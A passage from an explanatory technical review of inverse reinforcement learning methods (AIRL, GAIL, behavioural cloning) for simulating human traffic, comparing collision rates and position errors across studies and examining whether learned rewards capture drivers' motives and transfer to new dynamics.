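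The February study used INTERACTION recordings of about 36,000 vehicles at 11 locations. The researchers trained seven AIRL models and seven BC models from different random seeds. For the final test, the models controlled 2,080 vehicles from recordings they had not trained on. Each simulation lasted ten seconds, with five decisions a second.

| Model | RMSE after 10 s | Vehicles that collided | Vehicles that left the road |
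|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 14.35 ± 0.42 m | 10.61 ± 1.87% | 5.88 ± 0.85% |
| AIRL | 13.63 ± 0.34 m | 0.65 ± 0.26% | 0.23 ± 0.07% |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the seven training runs. AIRL's average position error is only 5% lower than BC's, but BC's collision rate is 16 times as high as AIRL's. Judged by position error alone, the two models would seem to drive about equally well.

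The AIRL model's accelerations and steering angles largely overlapped with the recorded ones. The main difference was that the recordings had a sharp peak at zero acceleration, while the model braked slightly more. The peak is partly artificial, because the researchers had set the acceleration and steering of stationary vehicles to zero when they prepared the data. In the all-way stop example, one simulated car waited at the line for less time than the recorded car. Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that some people stop for several seconds and others only briefly, so a single difference like this doesn't show that the model is wrong.

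In December 2025, Konstantinidis and colleagues tested their newer, instance-centred network on INTERACTION (5,109 road users) and the DeepScenario recordings (19,632 road users). They again trained each model seven times and simulated ten seconds. The table gives mean FDE. The DeepScenario collision figures include only collisions between vehicles.

| Model | DeepScenario FDE | Collided | Off-track | INTERACTION FDE | Collided | Off-track |
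|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 16.73 m | 26.16% | 49.17% | 17.44 m | 22.59% | 30.65% |
| BC, new network | 7.75 m | 14.71% | 10.51% | 10.28 m | 13.98% | 9.65% |
| AIRL, simple older network | 9.28 m | 1.61% | 0.61% | 10.12 m | 0.57% | 0.30% |
| AIRL, small new network | 7.59 m | 0.66% | 0.57% | 8.78 m | 0.40% | 0.32% |
| AIRL, new network | 7.09 m | 0.38% | 0.57% | 8.34 m | 0.38% | 0.30% |
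| Recorded road users | 0 m | 0.16% | 0.83% | 0 m | 0% | 0.51% |

The fairest comparison is between behavioural cloning (BC) and AIRL on the full-size new network. On both datasets, the BC vehicles collided more than 35 times as often as the AIRL vehicles.

On DeepScenario, AIRL and BC differed little in overall position error, but AIRL was better for vehicles and BC was slightly better for pedestrians and cyclists, who make up 44% of the tracks. For vehicles, AIRL's error was 9.69 metres and BC's was 11.40. For pedestrians and cyclists, AIRL's error was 4.43 metres and BC's was 4.03, while assuming constant velocity gave an even lower error of 3.99. Most pedestrians and cyclists don't change speed or direction abruptly, so a learned model can improve little on constant velocity over ten seconds.

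An error of 9.69 metres is the distance a car covers in one second at 35 km/h. The simulation gives each vehicle a route, so large errors rarely come from a car choosing the wrong exit. Most of the error probably comes from timing, such as a car setting off a second too early.

On DeepScenario, the choice of network also affected position error at least as much as the choice between BC and AIRL. The crash rate depended mainly on the training method. AIRL with the simple older network predicted positions less accurately than BC with the new one, but it crashed far less. Konstantinidis and colleagues retrained the graph-based network from 2024 with AIRL for this comparison, and its position error was 7.79 metres, almost the same as BC's.

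### How safe is a collision rate of 0.38%?

No recorded vehicle in the INTERACTION test collided, while 0.38% of the AIRL vehicles did. If each AIRL vehicle drove for the full ten seconds, that is about one collision every 44 minutes of driving. The cloned cars collided about once every 72 seconds. The AIRL vehicles therefore crash much less often than the cloned ones, but still far more often than people do.

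Whether the match is close enough depends on the use. Amaya (2022) applied an adversarial IRL method to real driving data and judged the result similar enough to human driving for the exploratory stage of testing automated vehicles, although some unwanted behaviour remained. When the aim is to find situations that confuse an automated vehicle, an occasional unrealistic crash does little harm, because an engineer can inspect the case and discard it. Estimating how often the vehicle would crash on a real road requires a much closer match, because collisions caused by flaws in the simulated drivers could easily outnumber the ones the estimate is meant to count.

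Because of the ten-second limit, a model that drifts slowly towards unrealistic states might pass the test but fail after a minute. Rahmani and colleagues list stability over long simulations among the requirements that earlier surveys of the field had not fully addressed.

### Why figures from different papers don't compare

On INTERACTION, the error reported for AIRL was an RMSE of 13.63 metres in February and a mean error of 8.34 metres in December. Because these are different measures, the drop of almost 40% doesn't establish that AIRL improved by that much.

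Konstantinidis and colleagues also report the RMSE divided by the share of vehicles that neither collided nor left the road, so we can work out the December RMSE. For the best AIRL model this score is 12.08, and about 99.3% of the vehicles avoided both failures, so the RMSE is about 12.0 metres. The change of average therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the apparent improvement.

The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the two papers treat crashed vehicles differently. The February simulation removed vehicles that collided or left the road, while the December evaluation kept them in. Removing them probably makes a model that crashes often look more accurate. Up to one in six BC vehicles failed in February, and if they no longer counted towards the position error, the comparison left out BC's worst drives. BC's error was only 5% above AIRL's in February, compared with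 23% in December. The new network may explain part of that change, but the treatment of crashes probably contributed. The February study also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

Results from other groups are even harder to compare. Gruver and colleagues reported an average displacement of about five metres on highD. This is lower than the CARIAD figures, but the data come from a motorway, where cars follow their lanes and rarely have to decide who goes first. Gruver and colleagues also don't give the length of the simulations or a result for BC or GAIL, so we can't judge whether five metres is good.

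With the style variable, the average error over the simulation is 4.93 metres, close to the final error of 5.61 metres. An error that grew steadily from zero would average half its final value, so these figures suggest that most of the error appeared early. A model that makes a large error at the start and then follows the recorded car needs different changes from one that drifts away slowly.

### Closed-loop training without an inferred reward

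Switching from BC to AIRL changes several things. The policy trains in a simulator, where it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. Its training signal comes from a discriminator instead of a direct comparison with recorded actions, and a survival bonus discourages crashes. AIRL is also supposed to infer a reward. The CARIAD comparisons measure the combined effect of these changes.

Bitzer gives the clearest evidence on the effect of training in a simulator. The study used ten-second recordings of German motorway entries and exits, and almost the same network for every training method. The model controlled every vehicle in a scene, about 26 on average.

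In closed-loop supervised training, one of the methods, the model drives through the whole scene, and the loss is the squared distance between its track and the recorded one. Because every step of the simulator is differentiable, training can calculate how a small change in an early action would have changed a later error. The method needs no discriminator or reward. The table compares it with cloning and with adversarial training, a variant of GAIL that also uses the differentiable simulator. The results are averages over five runs.

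| Training | Vehicles that collided | Frames off the road | ADE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.80% | 0% | 5.31 m |
| BC, distance loss | 3.10% | 4.36% | 4.15 m |
| BC, likelihood loss | 2.67% | 6.42% | 2.22 m |
| Closed-loop supervised | 0.51% | 0.68% | 1.25 m |
| Adversarial + BC | 1.70% | 2.95% | 1.95 m |
| Adversarial + closed-loop supervised | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.93 m |
| The same, with a collision penalty | 0.17% | 2.28% | 1.47 m |

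Closed-loop supervised training, which started from the clone with the distance loss, cut that clone's collision rate by a factor of six and its position error by more than two thirds. So a driver model can improve a great deal through training in a simulator, even without an inferred reward.

A second experiment supports this. The model controlled only one car during training while the others replayed their recorded tracks, so it was trained on fewer of the situations that several learned drivers create together. When it then controlled all the cars, they were off the road in 1.46% of frames and its position error was 1.69 metres, compared with 0.68% and 1.25 metres for the model that controlled every car during training.

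The CARIAD researchers used the same principle before they turned to AIRL. In *Multi-Step Training for Predicting Roundabout Traffic Situations*, Sackmann, Leemann and colleagues (2021) trained a model by running it repeatedly and minimising its long-term error. Its predictions were more robust and precise than those from cloning single steps, on more than 1,000 recorded tracks from two roundabouts.

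Bitzer's closed-loop supervised model is deterministic, so the same starting situation always leads to the same drive. Its scores barely show this limitation. At the all-way stop described earlier, such a model could not go half the time and wait half the time. If nothing in the scene indicated which the driver would do, the squared-distance loss would favour stopping halfway. Bitzer suggests that motorway scenes may contain few such choices, in which case a deterministic model suits them well. The result may not hold at junctions.

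Adversarial training can produce a stochastic policy. Combining it with the closed-loop supervised loss gave the lowest position error and matched the recorded speeds more closely than either method alone. The discriminator therefore seems to help, though not necessarily by inferring a reward.

A model can become safer and less realistic at the same time. The collision penalty cut the best combination's collision rate from 0.39% to 0.17%, but the cars then spent about four times as much of their time off the road, and their accelerations matched the recorded ones less well. The hand-written rules are a more extreme case. Their cars never left the road and crashed less often than the cloned ones, yet they had the largest position error in the table.

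### GAIL on the same kind of roads

Koeberle and colleagues compared GAIL, which also infers no reward, with BC at three sites from the INTERACTION dataset. In each 15-second simulation, one car followed a learned policy while the others replayed recorded trajectories.

| Site | BC: ADE | BC: episodes with a collision | GAIL: ADE | GAIL: episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 14.26 m | 75% | 6.67 m | 30% |
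| Roundabout | 14.16 m | 79% | 5.98 m | 41% |
| Intersection | 11.50 m | 46.5% | 7.22 m | 28% |

GAIL more than halved the position error at two of the sites, a much larger improvement than AIRL achieved over BC in the CARIAD studies. This isn't evidence that GAIL is the better method, because a small training set may have made BC unusually weak. Koeberle and colleagues trained a separate model for each site on 1,200 scenarios, many of them short. The replayed cars also kept the traffic close to what really happened, which should make it easier for a learned driver to stay near its recorded position.

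We can't compare GAIL's collision rates with the 0.38% from the CARIAD tests either, because there every car could brake for the others.

As in Bitzer's study, adding a penalty could reduce crashes but make the model less accurate. At the merge, a collision penalty and a forward-movement reward made GAIL safer but raised its position error from 6.67 to 7.50 metres. At the roundabout, the same additions improved both safety and accuracy, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

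### Driving well without human data

Researchers can also write the reward by hand and let the cars learn by self-play. Members of the CARIAD group tried this in *Parameter Sharing Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Multi-Agent Driving Behavior in Roundabout Scenarios* (Konstantinidis, Hofmann and colleagues, 2021). They assumed only that drivers want to move forward, avoid collisions and keep their accelerations low.

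*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea on a far larger scale. According to Konstantinidis and colleagues, its simulated cars drove more than 1.6 billion kilometres in randomly generated traffic. The model achieved state-of-the-art results on three automated driving benchmarks without training on them or on human driving data.

This is strong evidence that competent driving does not require human recordings or an inferred reward, but weaker evidence that humanlike driving does not. A benchmark for automated driving mainly rewards a car for reaching its destination safely, while simulated human drivers should also reproduce the habits that make people difficult to drive among, such as following too closely or rolling through a stop line. Konstantinidis and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning produces realistic behaviour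 only if the reward is carefully tuned, and they use recordings to avoid that tuning.

### Does inferring a reward make the driving more realistic?

A direct test would compare AIRL with GAIL by changing only the form of the discriminator and keeping the network, simulator, survival bonus and action noise the same. None of the studies of recorded traffic described above does this. The CARIAD papers compare AIRL with BC and with AIRL on other networks, but not with GAIL. Bitzer and Koeberle and colleagues test adversarial training, but not AIRL.

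The closest comparisons use artificial demonstrators. In the 2017 benchmarks by Fu and colleagues, AIRL and GAIL imitated about equally well. In the lane-change simulations by Wang and colleagues, AIRL succeeded slightly more often. But those demonstrators followed hand-written rules, which may be easier to express as a reward than human driving.

*GoIRL*, a 2025 method that uses IRL to predict the paths of other road users, offers some support for inferring a reward. Its developers report that it generalises better than existing supervised models, which they say tend to overfit to behaviour in the training data. But they compared complete systems, so the advantage could also come from differences in how the systems represent the road or generate paths.

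In the work on recorded traffic, even the distinction between AIRL and GAIL is unclear. AIRL differs from GAIL in building the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator. The February 2025 paper gives the formula for doing so. The December paper doesn't mention the formula and describes a discriminator network that outputs D directly. It keeps the surrogate reward, log D − log(1 − D), but Koeberle and colleagues used the same expression with a discriminator they called GAIL.

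If the December model works as described, it differs from GAIL mainly in its training signal, its survival bonus and the noise it adds to the human actions. Its discriminator, like GAIL's, would contain no reward once the policy matched the recordings. The low crash rates would still be real, but they would be evidence that adversarial training in a closed loop works, not that the model had inferred what drivers want.

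There is little theoretical reason to expect GAIL and AIRL to differ much on familiar roads, because they would drive equally well if both matched the recordings perfectly. Inferring a reward, as AIRL does, could make training faster or more stable, but the tests on recorded traffic haven't measured that separately.

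## Do the learned rewards describe what drivers want?

There is little evidence so far that the learned rewards describe what drivers want. Researchers can't observe a driver's true reward, so they mostly judge a learned reward by the driving it produces. That is a weak test, because drivers with different motives can drive in the same way. The studies that go furthest in interpreting learned rewards are mostly about motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians, and they also rely on predictions of behaviour.

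### Plotting the reward around a car

Gruver and colleagues learned rewards from the highD motorway recordings. They acknowledge that a learned reward is difficult to check when the true one is unknown, so they instead plotted the learned reward at points around a car and compared the learned policy's tracks with the recorded ones.

The researchers interpret their plot of the learned reward as reflecting the aim of changing lanes. The plot can expose an obvious fault, such as a high reward for driving into the car ahead, but it can't show why the driver changes lanes. The reward depends on the action as well as the situation, so with perfect training it equals the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities. It is therefore high for the actions drivers usually take, whatever their reasons. A driver who likes the left lane and a driver who only wants to pass a lorry would produce the same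 plot if they steered left at the same moments.

Comparing tracks has a similar weakness. The tracks come from a policy trained on the learned reward, so a close match shows only that the reward can train a good driver. A poor match is also hard to interpret. Gruver and colleagues also applied their method to aircraft near airports, where the final position error averaged 785 metres. We can't tell from that figure whether the reward was wrong or the policy had failed to maximise it.

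### What the discriminators actually learn

The theoretical case that AIRL recovers a reward holds only if g depends on the situation alone and the h terms absorb the rest. Most of the driving studies use an unrestricted discriminator, although Fu and colleagues warned in 2017 that this makes it difficult to infer an agent's intentions.

*Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (2022) comes closest to the recommended form. It uses both g and the h terms, and states that the adversarial approach can recover the actual reward up to a constant. But its g also depends on the action, so g can represent the whole advantage, and Fu and colleagues' proof doesn't apply. *ReMAV* (Sharif and Marijan, 2023) used AIRL to study an automated vehicle in simulation, and its discriminator also takes both situations and actions as input.

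| Study | Whose driving | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantinidis and colleagues, February 2025 | People at junctions, merges and roundabouts | $f(o,a)$ |
| Konstantinidis and colleagues, December 2025 | People in INTERACTION and DeepScenario | $D(o,a)$ |
| Gruver and colleagues | People on motorways | $r(s,a \mid z)$ |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated, rule-based drivers | $f(s,a)$ plus four weighted terms |
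| Sharif and Marijan | A simulated automated vehicle | $D(s,a)$ |
| *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* | Drivers in simulated cooperative tasks | $g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$ |

Here o is what the driver can observe and z is the driving style. None of the six uses a state-only reward.

The February 2025 paper describes AIRL as reconstructing the reward that best explains how real drivers behave. This is true in that the reward can train a policy that behaves similarly. But if training succeeds, f is the logarithm of the policy, so anyone with the policy could calculate f, and f adds no evidence about the drivers' motives. The hand-set survival bonus doesn't describe their motives either.

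In December, Konstantinidis and colleagues noted that the reconstructed reward can differ from one experiment to the next, partly because it depends on how good the discriminator is. A step gets a surrogate reward of −0.41 if the discriminator assigns a 60% probability that it is simulated, and −4.6 if that probability is 99%. The recorded drivers are the same in both cases, so the difference can't reflect what they want.

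Heavy traffic adds another source of error. Rahmani and colleagues point out that each driver's behaviour depends strongly on the surrounding vehicles, which makes the discriminator's feedback noisy and unreliable. For example, a simulated car may brake sensibly because its neighbour swerves in a way no person would. If the discriminator's training data has no examples of people braking in that situation, it may give the braking a low reward even though only the neighbour's behaviour was unrealistic.

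None of this matters much for a traffic simulator, which only needs a reward that trains realistic drivers.

### Near misses and shared spaces

Researchers at the University of British Columbia have tried to learn more from the rewards. They studied close encounters between road users, whose tracks they extracted from video using computer vision.

*Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions* (Mah'd Alsaleh, 2021) studies three spaces in Vancouver and New York that cyclists and pedestrians share, and treats the reward weights as a description of people's goals and preferences. Two other theses use video from a congested intersection in Shanghai. *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nasernejad, 2021) studies pedestrians and vehicles, and *Modelling motorcyclist-pedestrian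 interactions using inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrade Lanzaro, 2021) studies motorcyclists and pedestrians. Of the three theses, only Nasernejad's includes vehicles such as cars, and it is mainly about pedestrians.

Both Shanghai theses used single-agent Gaussian process IRL and multi-agent AIRL. The first fits a flexible reward to one person's behaviour and treats that person as the only decision-maker. In the second, both people have rewards and respond to each other. In *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses*, Lanzaro, Sayed and Alsaleh (2022) found that multi-agent AIRL predicted tracks and evasive actions better than the single-agent model. It also accurately predicted the post-encroachment time, which is the gap between one person leaving a spot and the other arriving there.

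However, Andrade Lanzaro inferred the motorcyclists' preferences from the single-agent reward, not from the model that predicted best. Nasernejad credits the highly nonlinear reward in the multi-agent model with capturing more complex behaviour, but a nonlinear reward is also harder to put into words. A simple weighted sum gives a fixed trade-off, such as a pedestrian accepting a two-metre detour to gain half a metre of clearance, whereas with a neural network the trade-off may differ in every situation.

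There is still a good reason to prefer a multi-agent model for studying motives. Suppose a motorcyclist keeps going and a pedestrian steps back. If a single-agent model treats the pedestrian's path as fixed, the pedestrian steps back whatever the motorcyclist does, so the decision to keep going looks harmless. In a multi-agent model, the pedestrian steps back because the motorcycle is coming and might not do so in time. The motorcyclist then appears to have accepted a risk, and the reward has to account for that. Mah'd Alsaleh reports that the single-agent rewards failed to capture this kind of mutual response, as do Lanzaro and colleagues.

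The inferred motives also depend on how researchers assume road users respond to each other. Mah'd Alsaleh compared Nash equilibrium with the logistic equilibrium described earlier. If a cyclist sometimes cuts dangerously close to a pedestrian, the reward in a Nash model has to make this a best response, whereas in a logistic model it can be a mistake. Mah'd Alsaleh tested how well the two models predicted people's decisions and evasive actions, which is useful evidence about behaviour but only indirect evidence about the reward.

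Recordings of near misses also leave out the people who avoided them. Suppose 1,000 motorcyclists each approach a pedestrian who is crossing, and 900 wait. Of the 100 who ride on, 20 have a near miss. A dataset of near misses contains only those 20, all of whom rode on. It may be useful for modelling what people do once a conflict has started, but it can't show how much motorcyclists in general want to avoid one.

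### When people are not noisily optimal

AIRL assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the advantage. If they don't, the reward is still fitted to their behaviour, so the error in the assumption becomes part of the learned reward.

Suppose, for example, that a driver approaches a queue of traffic many times. On one approach in ten, they are looking at a phone and brake too late. On the rest, they are watching the road and brake in time on 99% of them, so they brake in time on 89% of approaches overall. If we assume that the driver always sees the queue, the inferred advantage of braking in time is log(0.891/0.109) ≈ 2.1. The correct value, from the approaches when they were watching, is log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. Distraction therefore appears in the learned reward as a much weaker wish to avoid a crash. Similarly, a learner driver who can't hold the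 car steady may appear not to care where it is in the lane.

Wrong assumptions about how far ahead drivers look have a similar effect. The February 2025 model makes five decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward five seconds away counts for 28% of its value. The discount factor is a training setting, not a measurement of human foresight. Suppose a driver's real discount factor is 0.97, and pulling out to overtake gives a reward of −1 now and a positive reward five seconds later. If the driver pulls out half the time, the later reward must be about 2.1 to offset the −1. A model that assumes 0.95 would infer 3.6, making the driver seem far keener to overtake than they are.

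A constant discount factor may be wrong. Skalse and Abate point to extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, describes people better. People also tend to give losses more weight than gains. The standard IRL models include neither tendency.

We can't reliably learn people's biases from the recordings along with their preferences, because a driver who prefers the right lane and usually chooses well makes the same choices as one who prefers the left lane and usually chooses badly. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning both together always allows degenerate solutions, even if the learning method favours simple explanations.

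### How large can the error be?

Skalse and Abate work out how far people may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong. If the reward must still rank all policies correctly, the maximum causal entropy model can be wrong only in the weight it gives the randomness bonus. Assuming that a driver is less consistent than they are scales up the inferred reward, which doesn't change the ranking. But the weight must be the same in every situation. A driver who concentrates at junctions and pays less attention on the motorway would wrongly appear to care more about what happens at junctions.

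A roughly correct reward may still be useful, so they also measure the size of the error with a distance called STARC (standardised reward comparison). STARC first removes any differences between two rewards that come from shaping or S'-redistribution, since these don't affect how the rewards rank policies. It then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

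On the two-lane road, the distance between the rewards of a driver who values the right lane at 1 and one who values it at 2 is 0. The distance from the first driver's reward is 1 for a driver who prefers the left lane, and 0.47 for one who values the right lane at 1 but also finds each lane change as unpleasant as losing 1 unit. Skalse and Abate regard a distance of 0.5 as very large.

They prove that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. For example, suppose the driver's discount factor is 0.9 but we assume 0.89. Rewards of 89.9 for choosing right and −100 for being in the right lane then fit the recorded 71.1% exactly, because 89.9 − 0.89 × 100 = 0.9. With the correct discount factor, the same rewards slightly favour the left lane, because 89.9 − 0.9 × 100 = −0.1.

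Small errors in measuring behaviour can be even more damaging, because we then cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below its maximum of 1. For example, if a driver chooses the right lane 50.1% of the time and we measure 49.9%, the inferred reward favours the other lane.

Both examples are extreme. The first depends on two huge rewards that almost cancel. With a state-only reward, the wrong discount factor would only change the value of the right lane from 1 to 1.01. The second depends on a driver who hardly cares which lane they are in, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have. The theorems therefore show that a nearly correct model of human behaviour doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, but not that errors in practice are this large. In experiments by Chan and colleagues,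 which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong assumptions about human behaviour did cause large errors, which shrank when the assumptions improved.

### A driver model that learned not to mind crashing

Errors absorbed into a reward are easier to spot when the reward has a few named features. Huang and colleagues used such a reward with an IRL method other than AIRL. In one motorway scene, the fitted weights favoured speed over comfort, and the model assigned a probability of nearly 75% to changing lanes to overtake. In another, the weights favoured comfort over speed, and the model assigned a probability of 88% to staying in the lane.

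These are plausible descriptions, but Huang and colleagues tested them by how well the model predicted each driver's path. Their measure was lenient because it counted only whichever of the three most probable paths ended closest to the real path. The weights could also be wrong even when the prediction is right. For example, a driver who stays in the lane because their exit is coming up would look like one who values comfort.

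*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) reports a more demanding test. In this study, mentioned earlier, a model based on IRL (but not AIRL) chose the correct manoeuvre in only 40% of cases. Its reward was a weighted sum of four features: keeping to a desired speed, staying near the centre of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. The researchers fitted separate weights to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left in the highD recordings.

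The fitting failed for 2,302 of them. In most of these cases, it seems to have been moving towards a reward for departing from the driver's desired speed. That makes little sense as a preference, and Siebinga and colleagues suggest that the speed feature may not suit real traffic.

They put each of the remaining 3,279 simulated drivers back in the scene its weights were learned from and gave it perfect knowledge of how the other cars would move. Every human driver in these scenes had changed lanes safely.

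| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Many of the collisions resulted from how the model penalised closeness to other cars, using a zone of fixed shape around each one. People changing lanes often entered this zone, so the model could fit their behaviour only by giving collision avoidance a low weight. With that weight, the simulated driver had no reason to change lanes, so it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle ahead. The fitted reward therefore implied little concern about crashing, even though the human driver had changed lanes safely.

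Fitting the weights to human behaviour made the fault worse. Siebinga and colleagues point out that, with hand-picked weights, the same features would probably have produced only a badly timed lane change.

The result doesn't carry over directly to AIRL. The simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, too short a horizon to explain why someone joins a slow lane to overtake a lorry further on. Each set of weights also came from a single lane change. AIRL usually represents the reward with a neural network, which isn't tied to a zone of fixed shape, but that flexibility can also hide errors. If a network can reproduce a distracted driver's behaviour by lowering the value of braking, the simulated driver will look realistic and the mistake will go unnoticed.

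### Checks that researchers could make

One easy check is to train AIRL several times with different random seeds and compare the learned rewards. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained seven AIRL models this way in February 2025, but they compared the models' position errors, collisions and departures from the road, not their rewards. If the seven rewards disagreed, at least some of them would be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because all the runs rely on the same assumptions and could share the same mistake.

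STARC could measure the disagreement without counting harmless differences, but its result depends on the dynamics we choose. On the two-lane road, a reward of 1 for being in the right lane and a reward of 0.9 for choosing right are at distance 0 with normal controls, but at distance 1 with reversed controls, where they favour opposite choices. To find out whether two learned rewards imply different motives, we would have to compare them under dynamics where those motives would lead to different choices, not only under the dynamics of the recordings. None of the driving studies in the table above reports such a comparison.

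Researchers can also test AIRL on simulated drivers whose rewards they know. They write a reward, train a driver on it, apply AIRL to the driver's behaviour and compare the learned reward with the original. Fu and colleagues ran this kind of test on small abstract problems, and Yu and colleagues ran it on simple games.

Sharif and Marijan had most of what they needed to do the same for driving. They trained their automated vehicle on a reward they wrote themselves, which added up distance and speed and subtracted 100 for a collision and 0.5 for being off the road. They then used AIRL to learn a reward from the vehicle's driving. But their aim was to find situations in which the vehicle might fail, and their research questions don't include whether the learned reward matches the one they wrote.

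Researchers treated a low surrogate reward as a sign that the vehicle was uncertain, and slightly disturbed the simulation at those moments. Disturbing pedestrians' movements this way raised the rate of collisions with them from under 1% to 49%. Disturbing every step raised it to only 20%, which is odd because those steps include the low-reward moments. On a straight road, the researchers counted a reward below −12.05 as low. At that threshold, the discriminator's output is D ≈ 0.000006, meaning it classified the vehicle's own driving as almost certainly an imitation. A low reward therefore probably marks driving that is unusual for this vehicle, which can be useful in testing even though it doesn't reveal what the vehicle was trained to achieve.

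An artificial driver can be made noisily optimal, as the algorithm assumes, so recovering its known reward would show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. To learn more about people, researchers could give artificial drivers human faults, such as looking away on one approach in ten or planning only two seconds ahead, and measure how far each fault moves the learned reward from the true one.

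## Does a learned reward still work when the dynamics change?

A state-only reward learned with AIRL can train a working policy in a maze whose walls have moved, or for a simulated robot with damaged legs. The new policy isn't always as good as one trained on the true reward. Only one test of this kind has involved driving, and it used artificial drivers.

Researchers test reward transfer by learning a reward in one environment and then using it to train a new policy in another.

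### Random problems, a maze and a damaged robot

Fu and colleagues ran three transfer tests in 2017. The first used the small random problems described earlier. After learning a reward, they replaced the dynamics with new random ones and computed the best policy for that reward. With the state-only reward, the policy performed as well as one computed from the true reward. With a reward that could also depend on the action, the policy did only slightly better than picking actions at random. They computed these policies directly instead of training them by trial and error, so the failure must come from the reward.

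In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go around the left side of a wall during the demonstrations, but around the right side in the new maze. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

The third test changed the robot's body instead of its surroundings. The demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that had learned to run forwards with its body turned sideways. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. Arnob (2020) explains in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same command produces about 150 times less torque in the disabled joints. With AIRL's state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown.

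| What the damaged ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results as "optimal or near-optimal", but AIRL's score of 130.3 is only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. AIRL closed about half the gap between the unchanged GAIL policy's score and the true-reward score. The scores are averages over five runs, with no measure of spread.

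The comparison with GAIL also favours AIRL, because AIRL's ant could train with its damaged legs and GAIL's could not. GAN-GCL's ant could too, but GAN-GCL had already learned poorly on the undamaged ant. The most informative comparison is between AIRL's two rewards, because they differ only in whether they can depend on the action. With the action-dependent reward, the damaged ant failed to move forwards at all.

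The shortfall against the true reward may arise because the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour, or because it favours the right behaviour but is harder to train on. Scoring both the 315.5 policy and the crawling policy with the learned reward could distinguish these explanations. If the 315.5 policy scores higher, training on the learned reward failed to find the best policy.

### Why later attempts failed

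Arnob repeated the maze and ant tests with soft actor-critic as the new training algorithm. Results in the maze varied widely, and the new policy could not relearn to move the disabled ant. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the rank condition discussed earlier, list two further papers from 2022 that found poor transfer with AIRL. They report that critics blame either the decomposability condition, as too idealised, or the unclear proof that training recovers the reward.

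Zhang and colleagues blame the training algorithm instead. They recommend learning the reward in the first environment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only data from the latest policy. To reuse the reward in the second environment, they recommend soft actor-critic (SAC), which explores more and also learns from old data.

They tested this on five transfers with five random seeds each. Three were between mazes with different walls. The other two were from the normal ant to the disabled one and to one with legs twice as long. They tried all four combinations of the two algorithms:

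| Learning the reward | Training the new policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | SAC | Close to training on the true reward in all five transfers |
| PPO | PPO | Beat the other methods in the simplest maze transfer, but fell behind PPO with SAC overall |
| SAC | SAC | Poor |
| SAC | PPO | Poor |

The scores appear only as learning curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely. Using 1,000,000 demonstration steps instead of 10,000 made little difference.

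The design separates the two explanations for the ant's shortfall. With PPO-learned rewards, switching the second algorithm from PPO to SAC improved the result, so a poor transfer score doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. With SAC as the second algorithm, switching the first from SAC to PPO also helped, which suggests that SAC had learned worse rewards.

Their explanation for the second effect is less convincing. They argue that algorithms such as SAC must weight old data by the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and that this ratio makes training noisy. But SAC's standard update doesn't use this ratio, and neither does the version Arnob used. A more plausible reason is the distortion caused by SAC's entropy term, which Zhang and colleagues had described in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

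The experiments also don't test what happens when the decomposability condition is violated. Fu and colleagues state that all their environments satisfy it, and the later tests used the same maze and ant or close variants. A failure in these environments is therefore more likely to come from training than from a violation of the condition. In traffic, a driver has little influence over much of what happens next, so the reward may remain undetermined however good the training algorithm is.

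### The one test with cars

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Objective-aware Traffic Simulation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied AIRL to traffic explicitly to handle new dynamics. In their method, PS-AIRL, all vehicles share one policy and one reward. Unlike the driving studies in the previous section, it uses a state-only reward with separate shaping terms, as Fu and colleagues recommend. They claim that the learned reward reflects a vehicle's true objective and stays the same when the dynamics change.

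For the transfer test they raised the vehicles' maximum acceleration from 2 to 5 m/s² and their maximum deceleration from 4 to 5 m/s². The test covered three junctions in Hangzhou and a network of 16 junctions in the city's Gudang area. Surveillance cameras had recorded when and where real vehicles entered these roads, but the driving itself was synthetic. Zheng and colleagues wrote a reward, trained an expert policy on it and used that policy's driving as the demonstrations. For a vehicle with speed v and gap g to the vehicle or traffic light ahead, the reward was

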